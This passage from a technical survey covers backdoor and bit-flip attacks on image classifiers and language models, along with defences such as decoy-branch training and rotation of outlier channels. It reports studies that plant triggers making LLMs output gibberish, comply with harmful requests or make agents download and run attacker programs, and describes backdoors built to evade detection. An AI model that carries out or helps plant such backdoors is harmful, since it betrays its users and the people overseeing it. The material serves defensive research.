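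The table gives average percentages before and after the edit, leaving out models on which the original attack succeeded less than 90% of the time.

| Dataset | Models | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Triggered images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6 → 0.3 | 95.4 → 93.9 | 2.3 → 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9 → 15.9 | 78.6 → 78.0 | 2.6 → 51.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0 → 1.3 | 70.7 → 70.4 | 0.8 → 56.4 |
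| All | 33 | 97.7 → 6.7 | 82.8 → 82.0 | 2.1 → 64.7 |

Nearly all the attacks that still succeed are Blended attacks on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the data poisoned, Blended still worked on 53.9% of images after the edit. The edit doesn't restore the correct label on every triggered image, partly because the trigger distorts the picture.

Average clean accuracy can hide the loss of a single class. The appendix also reports recall, the share of a class's images that the model still recognises, apparently for the target class. On CIFAR-100 with 5% poisoning by TrojanNN, a patch attack, recall fell from 90% to zero. The edited model had stopped predicting the target class, which would automatically bring attack success to zero. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because that class makes up just 1% of the test set. Recall fell less with BadNets, from 91% to 70%.

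Karayalçin and colleagues stress that the method is a research tool, not a practical defence, because it requires images with the attacker's trigger, which a real defender seldom has. Reconstructing the trigger first, as Neural Cleanse tries to do, might let the defender make such images, but an approximate trigger could give a different direction.

In the experiments, subtle triggers such as WaNet entered the [CLS] token in earlier layers than visible patches did. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the model can detect a subtle, spread-out trigger in each token separately, while a fixed pattern looks different from one image patch to the next. Each attack behaved similarly across datasets, and results on DeiT-S and Swin-S were similar.

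### A detector that needs no images

Because subtle triggers appear in early layers, Karayalçin and colleagues developed a detector that needs only the model's weights. The classifier's final matrix has one row c_i for each class. A ViT's residual stream uses the same coordinates in every layer, so the defender can compare c_i directly with the matrices that write to the stream in the first few layers. A strong match suggests a shortcut from an early feature to that class.

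For each class, the detector scores the entries of |c_iᵀW| that exceed a threshold t. It then compares the two highest scores:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t)

where σ is the standard deviation of all the scores except the highest. A model with Z above 3 is suspicious. If the top score is 40, the next is 4 and σ is 3, Z is 12, and the top class is probably the target.

The check takes about a minute per model. It easily detected WaNet and BPP, which subtly reduces an image's colour depth. SSBA, whose faint trigger varies from image to image, was often borderline, and the method failed on patch attacks such as TrojanNN. Its strengths are therefore roughly the opposite of those of attention blocking. A defender has to choose t and the number of layers in advance, and SSBA exceeded the limit at fewer of the settings tested than WaNet did. Karayalçin and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker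 who controls training could evade the detector fairly easily.

### Decoy shortcuts for both kinds of network

Zhu and colleagues propose Trapping and Removing (TR), a training-time defence that has worked on both CNNs and ViTs. It adds a small branch beside the main network, lets that branch learn the backdoor, and deletes the branch after training. Abad and colleagues use the same abbreviation for an older defence, Trap and Replace.

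The idea relies on triggers being easier to learn than ordinary objects. Clean images vary widely, but poisoned images share a pattern that predicts the target label, so a shallow decoy branch can learn it quickly. In the first few epochs on CIFAR-10, the decoy had higher attack success and lower clean accuracy than the main network. But without further measures, the main network eventually learns the trigger too.

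Zhu and colleagues therefore weight the two branches by the entropy of their predictions, a measure of uncertainty. The main branch's weight is

w_o = E_o / (E_o + E_h)

where E_o is its own entropy and E_h is the decoy's. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the main branch gets a weight of 0.9. It can then learn clean images that the decoy has already mastered, instead of losing them when the decoy is deleted. Extra loss terms push the two branches towards different features and predictions, and keep the decoy on the course it took in earlier epochs. All of these terms were necessary. Leaving out any one of the four allowed WaNet to keep more than 80% success in the CIFAR-10 tests.

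On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-100, TR cut the average attack success rate from 96.18% to 0.01%, while clean accuracy fell only from 75.22% to 74.36%. TR also needed less computation than the rival training-time defences. On a small CNN, training took 1,332 seconds with TR, 1,052 seconds without it, and 13,691 seconds with the slowest rival.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three ViTs on ImageNet data poisoned with BadNets. The table covers the four cases in which the attack succeeded when no defence was used. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attack failed on the two smaller models even without a defence.

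| Model | Poisoned data | Attack success, undefended → TR | Clean accuracy, undefended → TR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T/16 | 10% | 97.89% → 0.76% | 71.08% → 69.82% |
| ViT-S/16 | 10% | 98.12% → 0.61% | 78.99% → 78.89% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1% | 97.02% → 1.26% | 81.90% → 81.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 10% | 97.27% → 0.08% | 81.55% → 81.79% |

The method has the same aim whatever the architecture, but its decoy is built differently in CNNs and ViTs. In a CNN the decoy is a short chain of convolutions, and in a ViT it is a smaller transformer with half as many blocks. Zhu and colleagues report that a quarter or three-quarters of the blocks also works, so the exact size doesn't seem critical.

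These ImageNet results are promising but cover only a visible patch, which is among the easier triggers to learn. On CNNs, subtle triggers such as WaNet were harder for the decoy to capture. Zhu and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks, one that made poisoned images harder to learn and another that kept them out of the decoy. TR cut both attacks' success rates to 0.01% or less, but these tests used ResNet-18. Showing that TR protects ViTs as well as CNNs would require the same tests on a ViT with spread-out triggers.

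TR also requires the defender to control training, so someone who downloads a trained ViT can't use the defence. Nor does TR protect against a backdoor that an attacker plants after training by flipping bits in the stored weights.

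## Poisoned training data in language models

A backdoor in a text classifier works much like one in an image classifier, except that the trigger is usually a word or phrase. *T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that correctly labels a scathing film review as negative. Adding the word "screenplay" makes it classify the same review as positive, with 95% confidence. Early defences protected small classifiers like this one, including LSTMs. Several of the assumptions behind those defences don't hold for LLMs, mostly for reasons that have little to do with attention.

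### Defences for small text classifiers

A defender can try to delete the trigger before the text reaches the classifier. ONION, a defence from 2021, removes each word in turn and measures how much the sentence's perplexity falls. Perplexity is calculated with a language model and is lower for more natural text. If, for example, removing one word cuts the perplexity from 300 to 90, while removing any other word changes it little, that one word probably doesn't belong, so ONION deletes it. The method fails if the trigger is a sentence structure or a writing style, because then no single word is out of place.

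Other defences test how stable a model's prediction is when the input is altered. *Pruning and Malicious Injection* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes two. STRIP mixes a suspicious sentence with clean ones and takes a label that rarely changes as a sign of a trigger. RAP adds a specially constructed word that lowers the target class's probability. The drop is large for a clean sentence but small for one that contains the trigger.

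T-Miner tries to reconstruct the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does for images. Neural Cleanse adjusts pixels gradually, which doesn't transfer directly to text because there is nothing halfway between two words. T-Miner instead trains a text generator against the suspect classifier. The generator changes texts from a source class as little as possible until the classifier assigns them to a target class. The words it adds are candidate triggers.

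T-Miner keeps the candidate phrases that change the classifier's label from s to t on most texts, then checks whether any of them stands out in the classifier's internal activations. It needs this check because even clean classifiers have some phrases that change the label of most inputs. The generator trains on nonsense text, so the defender needs no clean data.

Azizi and colleagues tested T-Miner on 1,100 clean and backdoored models, including LSTMs, bidirectional LSTMs and transformers, trained for five tasks. It classified 98.75% of them correctly. They also report that it withstood attackers who knew the method and targeted each of its components.

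A defender who has the training data can filter it. Activation clustering, for example, takes the examples that share a label and groups them by the activations they produce in the model. Poisoned examples often form their own group because the model classifies them by the trigger rather than their content. The defender deletes that group and retrains the model.

### Which assumptions LLMs break

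*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) defines a backdoor for a classifier with a fixed list of labels, one of which is the attacker's target. The overview covers images and video, but the text defences above mostly rely on the same definition.

| Assumption | What changes in an LLM | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a few labels | It writes text of any length from a large vocabulary | Open-ended generation |
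| The attacker has one fixed target class | The target may be gibberish, a change of language or a harmful command | Open-ended generation |
| People can inspect the training data | Pre-training uses hundreds of billions of tokens or more | Scale |
| The defender can afford to retrain | One training run occupies many processors for days or months | Scale |
| A few neurons hold the backdoor | Attention spreads information over many heads and layers | Partly architecture |

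T-Miner has to search each pair of source and target classes. A sentiment classifier with two labels has two such pairs. If we treated each token in a vocabulary of 150,000 as a label, there would be about 22.5 billion pairs, and they would cover only answers one token long. A recurrent language model with the same vocabulary would have the same number of pairs.

The last row of the table comes from Zhao and colleagues, who argue that pruning single neurons has little effect in a transformer because so much of the network is redundant. The network's size probably contributes to that redundancy, so attention may not be the only cause.

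### A certificate from a thousand models

With some defences, the defender can prove that a limited number of poisoned examples won't change an answer. The defender divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and takes a vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example, so one added example can affect only one model.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on an email, with 700 for "legitimate" and 300 for "spam". In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one "legitimate" vote into a "spam" vote, which shortens the lead by two. After 199 poisoned examples the result is 501 to 499, and after 200 it is a tie. The vote can therefore tolerate about 200 poisoned examples, whatever they contain. The proof holds for both LSTMs and transformers because it does not depend on the models' layers.

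This is difficult with LLMs because each model needs its own data. By a common rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens. A thousand such models would need 260 trillion tokens and a thousand times the computation of training one. If the defender instead divided the original 260 billion tokens among the thousand models, each would get 260 million, enough for only 13 million parameters.

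Generating text adds to the computation because all 1,000 models would have to run for every token. Long answers from different models would almost never match, so the models would have to vote on one token at a time. The attacker could then succeed by changing the result of the vote on a single token.

Using fewer models weakens the guarantee. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, the winning answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes, so even a unanimous vote would require at least 501 models. This calculation is pessimistic because it treats one poisoned document as enough to control a model. In practice, a model trained on only one probably won't learn the backdoor.

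Pre-training one model and dividing only the fine-tuning data would take less compute. The certificate would then cover poisoned fine-tuning examples but not a backdoor learned during pre-training.

### The 250-document result

Earlier experiments on poisoned pre-training data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, which would be hard to plant unnoticed. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models need more poisoned data. For this study, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 transformers from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

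Souly and colleagues trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated every configuration with three random seeds. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

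The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, with a final increase in perplexity of more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the normal training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In graphs published by Anthropic, the final increase was about 240 for the 600-million-parameter model and roughly 400 to 500 for the larger ones. The larger models' extra clean training data therefore did not protect them.

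Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though the poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

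Adding more clean data to the training mixture is therefore a poor defence. Training on clean data after the poisoned data works somewhat better. In the Pythia experiments, at least 1,700 further steps on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier training.

The main pre-training experiment tested only an attack that makes the model output gibberish, and none of the pre-trained models went through the safety training that normally precedes release. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. Anthropic similarly cautions that the result may not extend to larger models or more harmful behaviours.

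Anthropic also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. A filter can help even if it misses many poisoned documents. In this experiment, a filter that caught 60% of the 250 documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who expected that filter could plant 625 documents and still get 250 through.

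### Other behaviours need different amounts

Later experiments mostly support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but the number needed varies widely. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), about 50 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters when they were fine-tuned on data sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The same method made GPT-3.5-turbo answer "Sure" to a harmful request and then stop without producing anything harmful.

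*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model, to install backdoors that make hidden calls to outside tools. No backdoor reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data. That success rate became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model also made the calls without the trigger, which makes the backdoor easy to detect. The number of poisoned examples therefore has to fall between a minimum that depends on the task and a maximum that depends on the amount of clean data.

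Model size doesn't predict these thresholds well. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested several kinds of backdoor on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Backdoors that cause misclassification worked almost perfectly on the models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, but worked on only 2 to 15% of inputs to Llama-3.1-8B. That same model was the most susceptible to backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

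The strongest challenge to the 250-document figure comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, with the original study. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned the pre-training data of three Qwen3 models, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. The table shows the share of prompts containing the trigger, here a rare string of symbols, for which at least one of 32 attempts included the malicious command.

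| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

The attack needed far more than 250 documents, and its success rates show no consistent relationship with the number of poisoned documents, their share of the training data or the size of the model. But each cell in the table is a single run, and at a higher dose, success rates in three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The table shows that this behaviour is harder to plant than gibberish, but it can't establish a threshold.

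The backdoor was much stronger when Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token data set and used a more ordinary trigger, a file path containing a company's name. Success on the same measure was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest, which included the command in about half of its individual attempts. All three were trained on the same amount of poison, so larger models were more vulnerable in this test. Clean post-training barely weakened the backdoor. The largest model's rate was 92.0% after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

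These results also weaken the case for two older defences. A filter that deletes odd words would either miss an ordinary file path or damage legitimate requests by removing it. A filter that looks for fake conversations in the training data would catch only the less effective kind of poison. Documents that stated the malicious rule in plain prose reached 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for documents that imitated a conversation.

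Hu and colleagues recommend checking the agent's actions before they run. A system can isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, allow only approved commands or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These measures work regardless of the trigger or the network's architecture.

### Poisoning without a trigger

Some attackers want a model to behave differently all the time, for example by favouring one company's products. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much text planted in public web comments would survive normal data processing. The researchers sampled 181,857 pages and simulated the planted comments without altering any live site.

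About 3.4% of the pages had comments, and text extraction kept 71.9% of the simulated comments. Rule-based, language and quality filters then passed 5.5% of the remaining pages. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. Ordinary filtering makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Having another model rewrite the training text removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the false or biased claims survived.

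Graf and colleagues also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two competing companies. Before fine-tuning, the resulting bias was about equally strong at every size. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, clean training left the backdoor almost intact. One likely reason is that clean examples never contain the trigger, so training does not directly correct the hidden behaviour, whereas a bias that is always active can change whenever the model is trained on related answers. The two studies also used different models and measures, so this explanation needs a direct test.

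General damage to a model's quality follows another pattern. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, replaced a share ε of the training tokens with poison and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C·ε^a

Here the harm depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, so adding clean data reduces the harm. In a simple, smooth model of training, the exponent a would be exactly 2, because the poison shifts the best weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near a smooth minimum the loss rises with the square of that shift. Halving the poisoned share would then cut the damage to a quarter.

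The measured exponents weren't whole numbers. Halder and colleagues reproduced this in a form of linear regression that has no attention and in which rare examples carry much of the information. They present the link to real LLMs as a hypothesis, but their result suggests that such damage needs no explanation specific to transformers.

### Attention heads and internal activations

Defenders can inspect some parts of a transformer that a recurrent network lacks. They can switch off one attention head at a time, or limit how much weight a head gives to any one token, and check whether this removes the suspicious behaviour without harming ordinary performance.

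Pruning heads should remove a backdoor confined to heads that are cut off from the others, as in the attack by Zhao and colleagues. They replaced one head in each layer of a transformer classifier with a malicious one. When the trigger was present, these heads added a fixed amount to the target class's score and left the other scores alone. Zhao and colleagues report that the attack succeeded at least 99.55% of the time and evaded Neural Cleanse, fine-pruning, STRIP and RAP, none of which tests whole heads. A backdoor learned from poisoned text is not isolated in this way and may be spread over many heads. To check whether pruning has removed a backdoor from an LLM, the defender also has to know which behaviour to look for.

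A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a defender trains on a model's internal activations. The defender of an LLM could train one on examples of known harmful and harmless behaviour without having the trigger, which the search for linear backdoor directions in ViTs requires. Such a probe might miss a backdoor whose behaviour is very different from the harmful examples.

An attacker can also build a backdoor from a direction in latent space that the network already needs. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of a ResNet-18 and a ViT to strengthen a direction that separates two classes. None of the five defences they tried, including fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse, removed the backdoor without making the model unusable. Both models were image classifiers, but the same approach could make it harder to find anything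 unusual in a language model with a probe.

Scanning for attention patterns relies on the trigger's influence over a whole answer. If a short string controls what the model writes, later tokens may keep giving that string high attention weight and the rest of the prompt little. A scanner can look for strings that have this effect in many different prompts. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ strings of three tokens, too many to try them all, so the scanner needs a way to narrow the search.

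Such a scan would need testing against attacks that train the model to keep its attention looking normal, as one attack on ViTs already does. Without that test, a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Limits on detection for every architecture

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that a dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor in a model, whatever its architecture or training procedure. The supplier adds a hidden check for a digital signature, and the backdoor activates only when the input contains a valid one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who can only query the model can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the clean version.

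Someone with access to the weights can find the backdoor in that construction, because the signature check is visible in them. Kalavasis and colleagues address this weakness for models that the supplier obfuscates before release, rewriting them so that they work as before but nobody can understand how. If a strong form of obfuscation and another standard cryptographic tool exist, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. The researchers extend the idea to language models by hiding the activating message inside ordinary-looking text.

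The proof applies to a supplier who controls the finished model, and who therefore has much more power than someone who plants documents on the web. It is also theoretical, and companies don't normally release models in this form. Eggen and colleagues bring the idea closer to practice with their ResNet and ViT, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable.

### If the same models were recurrent

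Most of these problems would remain if the language model were recurrent instead of a transformer. A recurrent model of the same size would have the same vocabulary and open-ended output, and would need a similar amount of data. A vote among 1,000 models would be just as impractical, and the signature-based backdoor would be just as hard to find by querying. Checking an agent's commands before they run would work equally well.

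In a recurrent network, a defender would have no attention heads or attention maps to inspect but could inspect the hidden state. Any information the network keeps about a trigger must pass through that state, which might make it easier to decide where to place a probe. The state could also lose that information over a long text, so some backdoors might fail without any defence.

Souly and colleagues trained only transformers, so it is not known whether 250 documents would also be enough to poison a recurrent LLM. Researchers could test this by training both kinds of network, matched for size and clean performance, on the same text and poisoned documents. They would need several random seeds for each network and a range of distances between the trigger and the answer, because recurrence and attention differ most in how they handle distance.

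## Bit flips in stored weights

Cleaning the training data can't protect a model whose weights change after training. However, most bit-flip attacks rely on memory faults that are sparse and occur only in certain cells, so an attacker can seldom flip many bits. A defence can therefore succeed by raising the number of flips needed to damage the model above the number the attacker can cause.

### Thirteen bits in a ResNet

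The founding result is for a CNN. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) stored the weights of a ResNet-18 as 8-bit integers, about 93 million bits in all, and chose the bits that would most increase the network's error when flipped. Flipping 13 of them cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

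The 8-bit format itself gave some protection against random flips because it limits how far a flip can move a weight. In a floating-point ResNet-18, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight could ruin the network.

### Defences built for CNNs

Binary weights take this idea further by restricting every weight to +a or −a. A flip can then only change a weight's sign, and an attacker needs many more flips to do the same damage. But the restriction also reduces clean accuracy. Duan and colleagues tested two such defences, BIN and RA-BNN, on ResNet32 and VGG16 with three image datasets. BIN lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 25 percentage points and RA-BNN by 3 to 18. Both require complete retraining. Neither binary weights nor robust retraining, which simulates flips during training, depends on convolution, so the main obstacle to using either on an LLM is the cost of retraining.

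Checksums and codes don't need retraining. *BitFlipScope* describes a method for ViTs that replaces the lowest bit of each parameter with a parity bit, chosen to make the number of ones even. If the number is later odd, the program sets that parameter to zero. For example, the 8-bit weight 37 becomes 36, or 00100100 in binary. A sign-bit flip turns it into −92, which has three ones, so the program replaces it with zero, which reduces the error from 128 steps to 36. However, two flips in the same weight would leave the number of ones even and go undetected.

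RADAR, whose published timing tests used ResNets, checks weights in groups and suppresses any group that no longer matches its stored signature. Liu and Chen tried it on LLMs with groups of 512 weights. In one test, they flipped each bit with a probability of 3 in 10,000. A group has 4,096 bits, so about 71% of groups would contain at least one flip. RADAR suppressed so much of the network that all four models failed in every trial. It did better against a few deliberately chosen flips. However, LLMs generate text one token at a time, and the software had to recheck the weights for every token, which more than doubled the time per token on the two largest models timed.

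*Aegis* (2023) attaches extra classifiers to a CNN's hidden layers. For each input, the program picks several at random and uses the prediction of the first that is confident enough. Damage to one layer or to the final classifier then affects only some inputs. The defender keeps the original weights fixed and trains the extra classifiers partly on a copy of the network with deliberately flipped bits.

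The paper also tests adaptive attacks that flip bits in the last layer of every extra classifier. With a budget of 50 flips, the defence remained effective, and it did better than an older design in which inputs exit at predictable layers.

The random choice helps only if inputs exit at different layers. In *An Empirical Study of Aegis*, Saragih, Goel and colleagues (2024) found that exits on MNIST were concentrated in the early layers, because even an early classifier can recognise a simple digit with confidence. An attacker could then target those layers. The loss of accuracy is also uncertain. When Duan and colleagues ran the official code on ResNet32 with CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 17.2 points, compared with 1.26 in the original paper.

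Early exits would be hard to use in an LLM. Each exit would need an output layer covering the whole vocabulary, which takes about 614 million weights for 150,000 tokens and activation vectors of length 4,096. The exits could share one output layer, but the attacker would then have a single target again. Attention causes a further problem, because a token that exits at layer 5 leaves no keys or values in the key-value cache for deeper layers, where later tokens need them. Of the CNN defences described here, random early exits are the clearest case where the architecture causes problems in addition to the overhead.

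### Backdoors planted by bit flips

An attacker may prefer a hidden backdoor to an obvious failure. The ProFlip attack flips bits in the stored weights so that the model assigns inputs containing a trigger to a class the attacker chose.

Saragih and colleagues used ProFlip with a budget of 50 flips against networks with *Aegis* exits. On a ResNet trained on MNIST, the attack succeeded on 34.9% of triggered images when the exits had no robustness training and on 22.4% when they did. Ordinary augmentation, such as rotating and blurring the training images, reduced success further, to 11.5%. On VGG16, robustness training made the attack slightly more successful. These results come from a small student project and need replication, but they suggest that part of the benefit may come from varied training examples rather than simulated flips.

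Checking the weights can detect such a backdoor even when the defender doesn't know the trigger, unless the attacker can also forge the check. Methods that look for unusual behaviour are less reliable. *BitFlipScope*, for example, can search for a damaged transformer block without a clean copy of the model. It scales each block's contribution by factors from 0.6 to 1.4 and looks for the block where scaling changes the loss most. A backdoor that doesn't affect how the model handles ordinary text might cause no unusual change in that test.

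### Why billions of weights don't prevent it

A few bit flips can severely reduce an LLM's accuracy, even though LLMs have far more weights than a ResNet. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) tested seven language models with between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters on two benchmarks. A single flip pushed accuracy below chance in all 14 tests on weights in a 16-bit format, and in 11 of 14 tests on 8-bit weights. The other three took three to seven flips. The altered weight always stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for extreme values wouldn't have found it.

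The evidence on how model size affects fragility is mixed. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller LLMs are more fragile. But in Liu and Chen's random-fault trials, Qwen2.5-7B failed 3.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-0.5B failed 0.2%. Both had the same error rate per bit, so the larger model had more flips in total.

Liu and Chen investigated the cause with OPT-125M, a small language model. They ran 500 trials in which each bit of the linear layers' weights had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. About 200,000 bits flipped per trial, yet perplexity usually stayed close to its normal value of about 25. It exceeded 100 in 26 trials (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst one. Redundancy therefore protects the model from most random faults.

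Liu and Chen then traced some of the failures to individual flips. The flipped weights multiply the same activation channel, 706, whose values reached about 6, while values in neighbouring channels typically lay between −0.2 and 0.2. One of these flips alone raised perplexity from 25 to about 2,480.

Large activations matter because the output error is the activation times the change in the weight:

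Δy = x·ΔW

Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 steps. With an illustrative scale of 0.01, ΔW is 1.28, so the output error is 6 × 1.28 = 7.68 on the outlier channel but at most 0.2 × 1.28 ≈ 0.26 on an ordinary one. This error doesn't depend on how many other weights the model has. Billions of redundant weights make a random flip less likely to hit a dangerous place, but an attacker doesn't choose at random.

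Flipping the sign bit of a weight that multiplies an outlier channel doesn't always cause a collapse. In the affected layer of OPT-125M, channel 706 multiplies 3,072 weights. At the experiment's error rate, about 60% of trials should include at least one sign-bit flip in those weights, but only 5.2% of trials failed. The damage must also depend on which output the weight feeds, on that output's scale factor and on how later layers process the error.

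Liu and Chen also confirmed single-flip failures in two larger models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In both, the damaged weight multiplied the most sensitive channel in its layer, with peak values of 9.4 and 141. The three confirmed cases are good evidence that this mechanism occurs, but not that it explains every dangerous bit.

### Spreading the outlier

Rotated Robustness, Liu and Chen's defence, mixes the outlier channel with others before the weights are applied. It uses an orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves the length of any vector it multiplies. Because QQᵀ is the identity matrix, the layer can compute

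XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The defender calculates QᵀW once and stores it in place of W. At run time, the program multiplies the activations by Q before applying the stored weights, so the output is the same except for rounding.

Suppose, for example, that two channels have activations (6, 0.2) and weights (0.5, −1), so the output is 3 − 0.2 = 2.8. A simple Q replaces a pair (a, b) with ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2). The activations become about (4.38, 4.10) and the weights about (−0.35, 1.06), and the output is still 2.8. But the largest activation falls from 6 to 4.38, so an error of 1.28 in one weight changes the output by at most 5.6 instead of 7.68.

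Each further round of mixing doubles the number of channels that share the outlier and divides its size in each by √2. A value of 6 spread evenly over 768 channels contributes 6/√768, or about 0.22, to each. The error from the same flip is then about 0.28, close to the error on an ordinary channel. The actual method uses blocks whose sizes are powers of two, so it splits 768 channels into blocks of 512 and 256. An outlier spread over the larger block gives an error of about 0.34.

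These figures count only the outlier's contribution. Other channels also contribute to the same coordinates, and the total can be larger. Liu and Chen therefore don't claim that the rotation lowers the largest activation for every input.

The rotation doesn't reduce the average squared error either. For a weight error of fixed size at a random position, that average depends only on the length of the activation vector, which Q preserves. Instead, the rotation spreads the total squared error more evenly across positions, so no position is exceptionally dangerous.

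To save computation, the method mixes sensitive channels more thoroughly than the rest. It ranks channels by their peak activations on 128 sequences of ordinary text and needs no retraining. To test whether the ranking matters, Liu and Chen assigned the channels at random while keeping the amount of mixing the same. After 100 chosen flips, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.31 with the ranking and about 181,000 without it. This is their strongest evidence that large activations contribute to the failures, because the two versions differed only in which channels were mixed most.

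### Results and costs on LLMs

Liu and Chen compared Rotated Robustness with RADAR, Forget and Rewire, and QuaRot, a rotation method designed to make low-precision LLMs more accurate. They repeated the search for damaging bits, up to 100 flips, on each defended model because the most damaging bits in the original model might be harmless after a defence has changed the weights. They also gave an attacker full knowledge of each defence and counted the flips needed to recreate a known single-flip failure.

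| Defence | Chosen flips before perplexity exceeds 100 (8 models) | Flips to recreate a known failure (3 models) | Extra time to read a prompt | Extra time per new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 18 | 1 | – | – |
| Forget and Rewire | At most 46 | 1 to 6 | 149 to 759% | 51 to 221% |
| RADAR | At most 100 | 2 | 2 to 5% | −1 to 131% |
| QuaRot | 40 to over 100 | 2,714 to 12,341 | 14 to 68% | 4 to 15% |
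| Rotated Robustness | 79 to over 100 | 1,906 to 12,197 | 5 to 14% | 0.5 to 10% |

Rotated Robustness adds less than 0.6% to the model's storage. Its advantage over QuaRot is clear only on the three smallest models. On the other five, which each have at least a billion parameters, perplexity did not exceed 100 within 100 flips under either method. An LLM that already uses a rotation like QuaRot's for efficiency may therefore have much of the same protection.

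Neither rotation method failed in 1,000 random-fault trials on each of four models. This is weak evidence for three of the models, because they failed only once or twice without a defence. Zero failures in 1,000 trials is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The worst perplexity is more informative, and on Qwen2.5-7B it fell from about 32,500 without a defence to 8.43 with Rotated Robustness.

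An informed attacker may need fewer flips than the thousands in the table. Liu and Chen counted the flips needed to recreate one particular error, but an attacker could look for a different error that suits the rotated weights. Their repeated search partly addresses this, though it used only one search method and stopped at 100 flips. The tests measured only general damage, so they don't show whether rotation prevents an attacker from planting a backdoor with a flip.

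The defence covers only the 8-bit weights of linear layers, not embeddings, scale factors, normalisation parameters or its own stored record of the rotation. This is a serious gap because *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) found that flips do the most damage in small tensors kept at high precision, such as biases in CNNs and normalisation weights in LLMs.

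### Forget and Rewire

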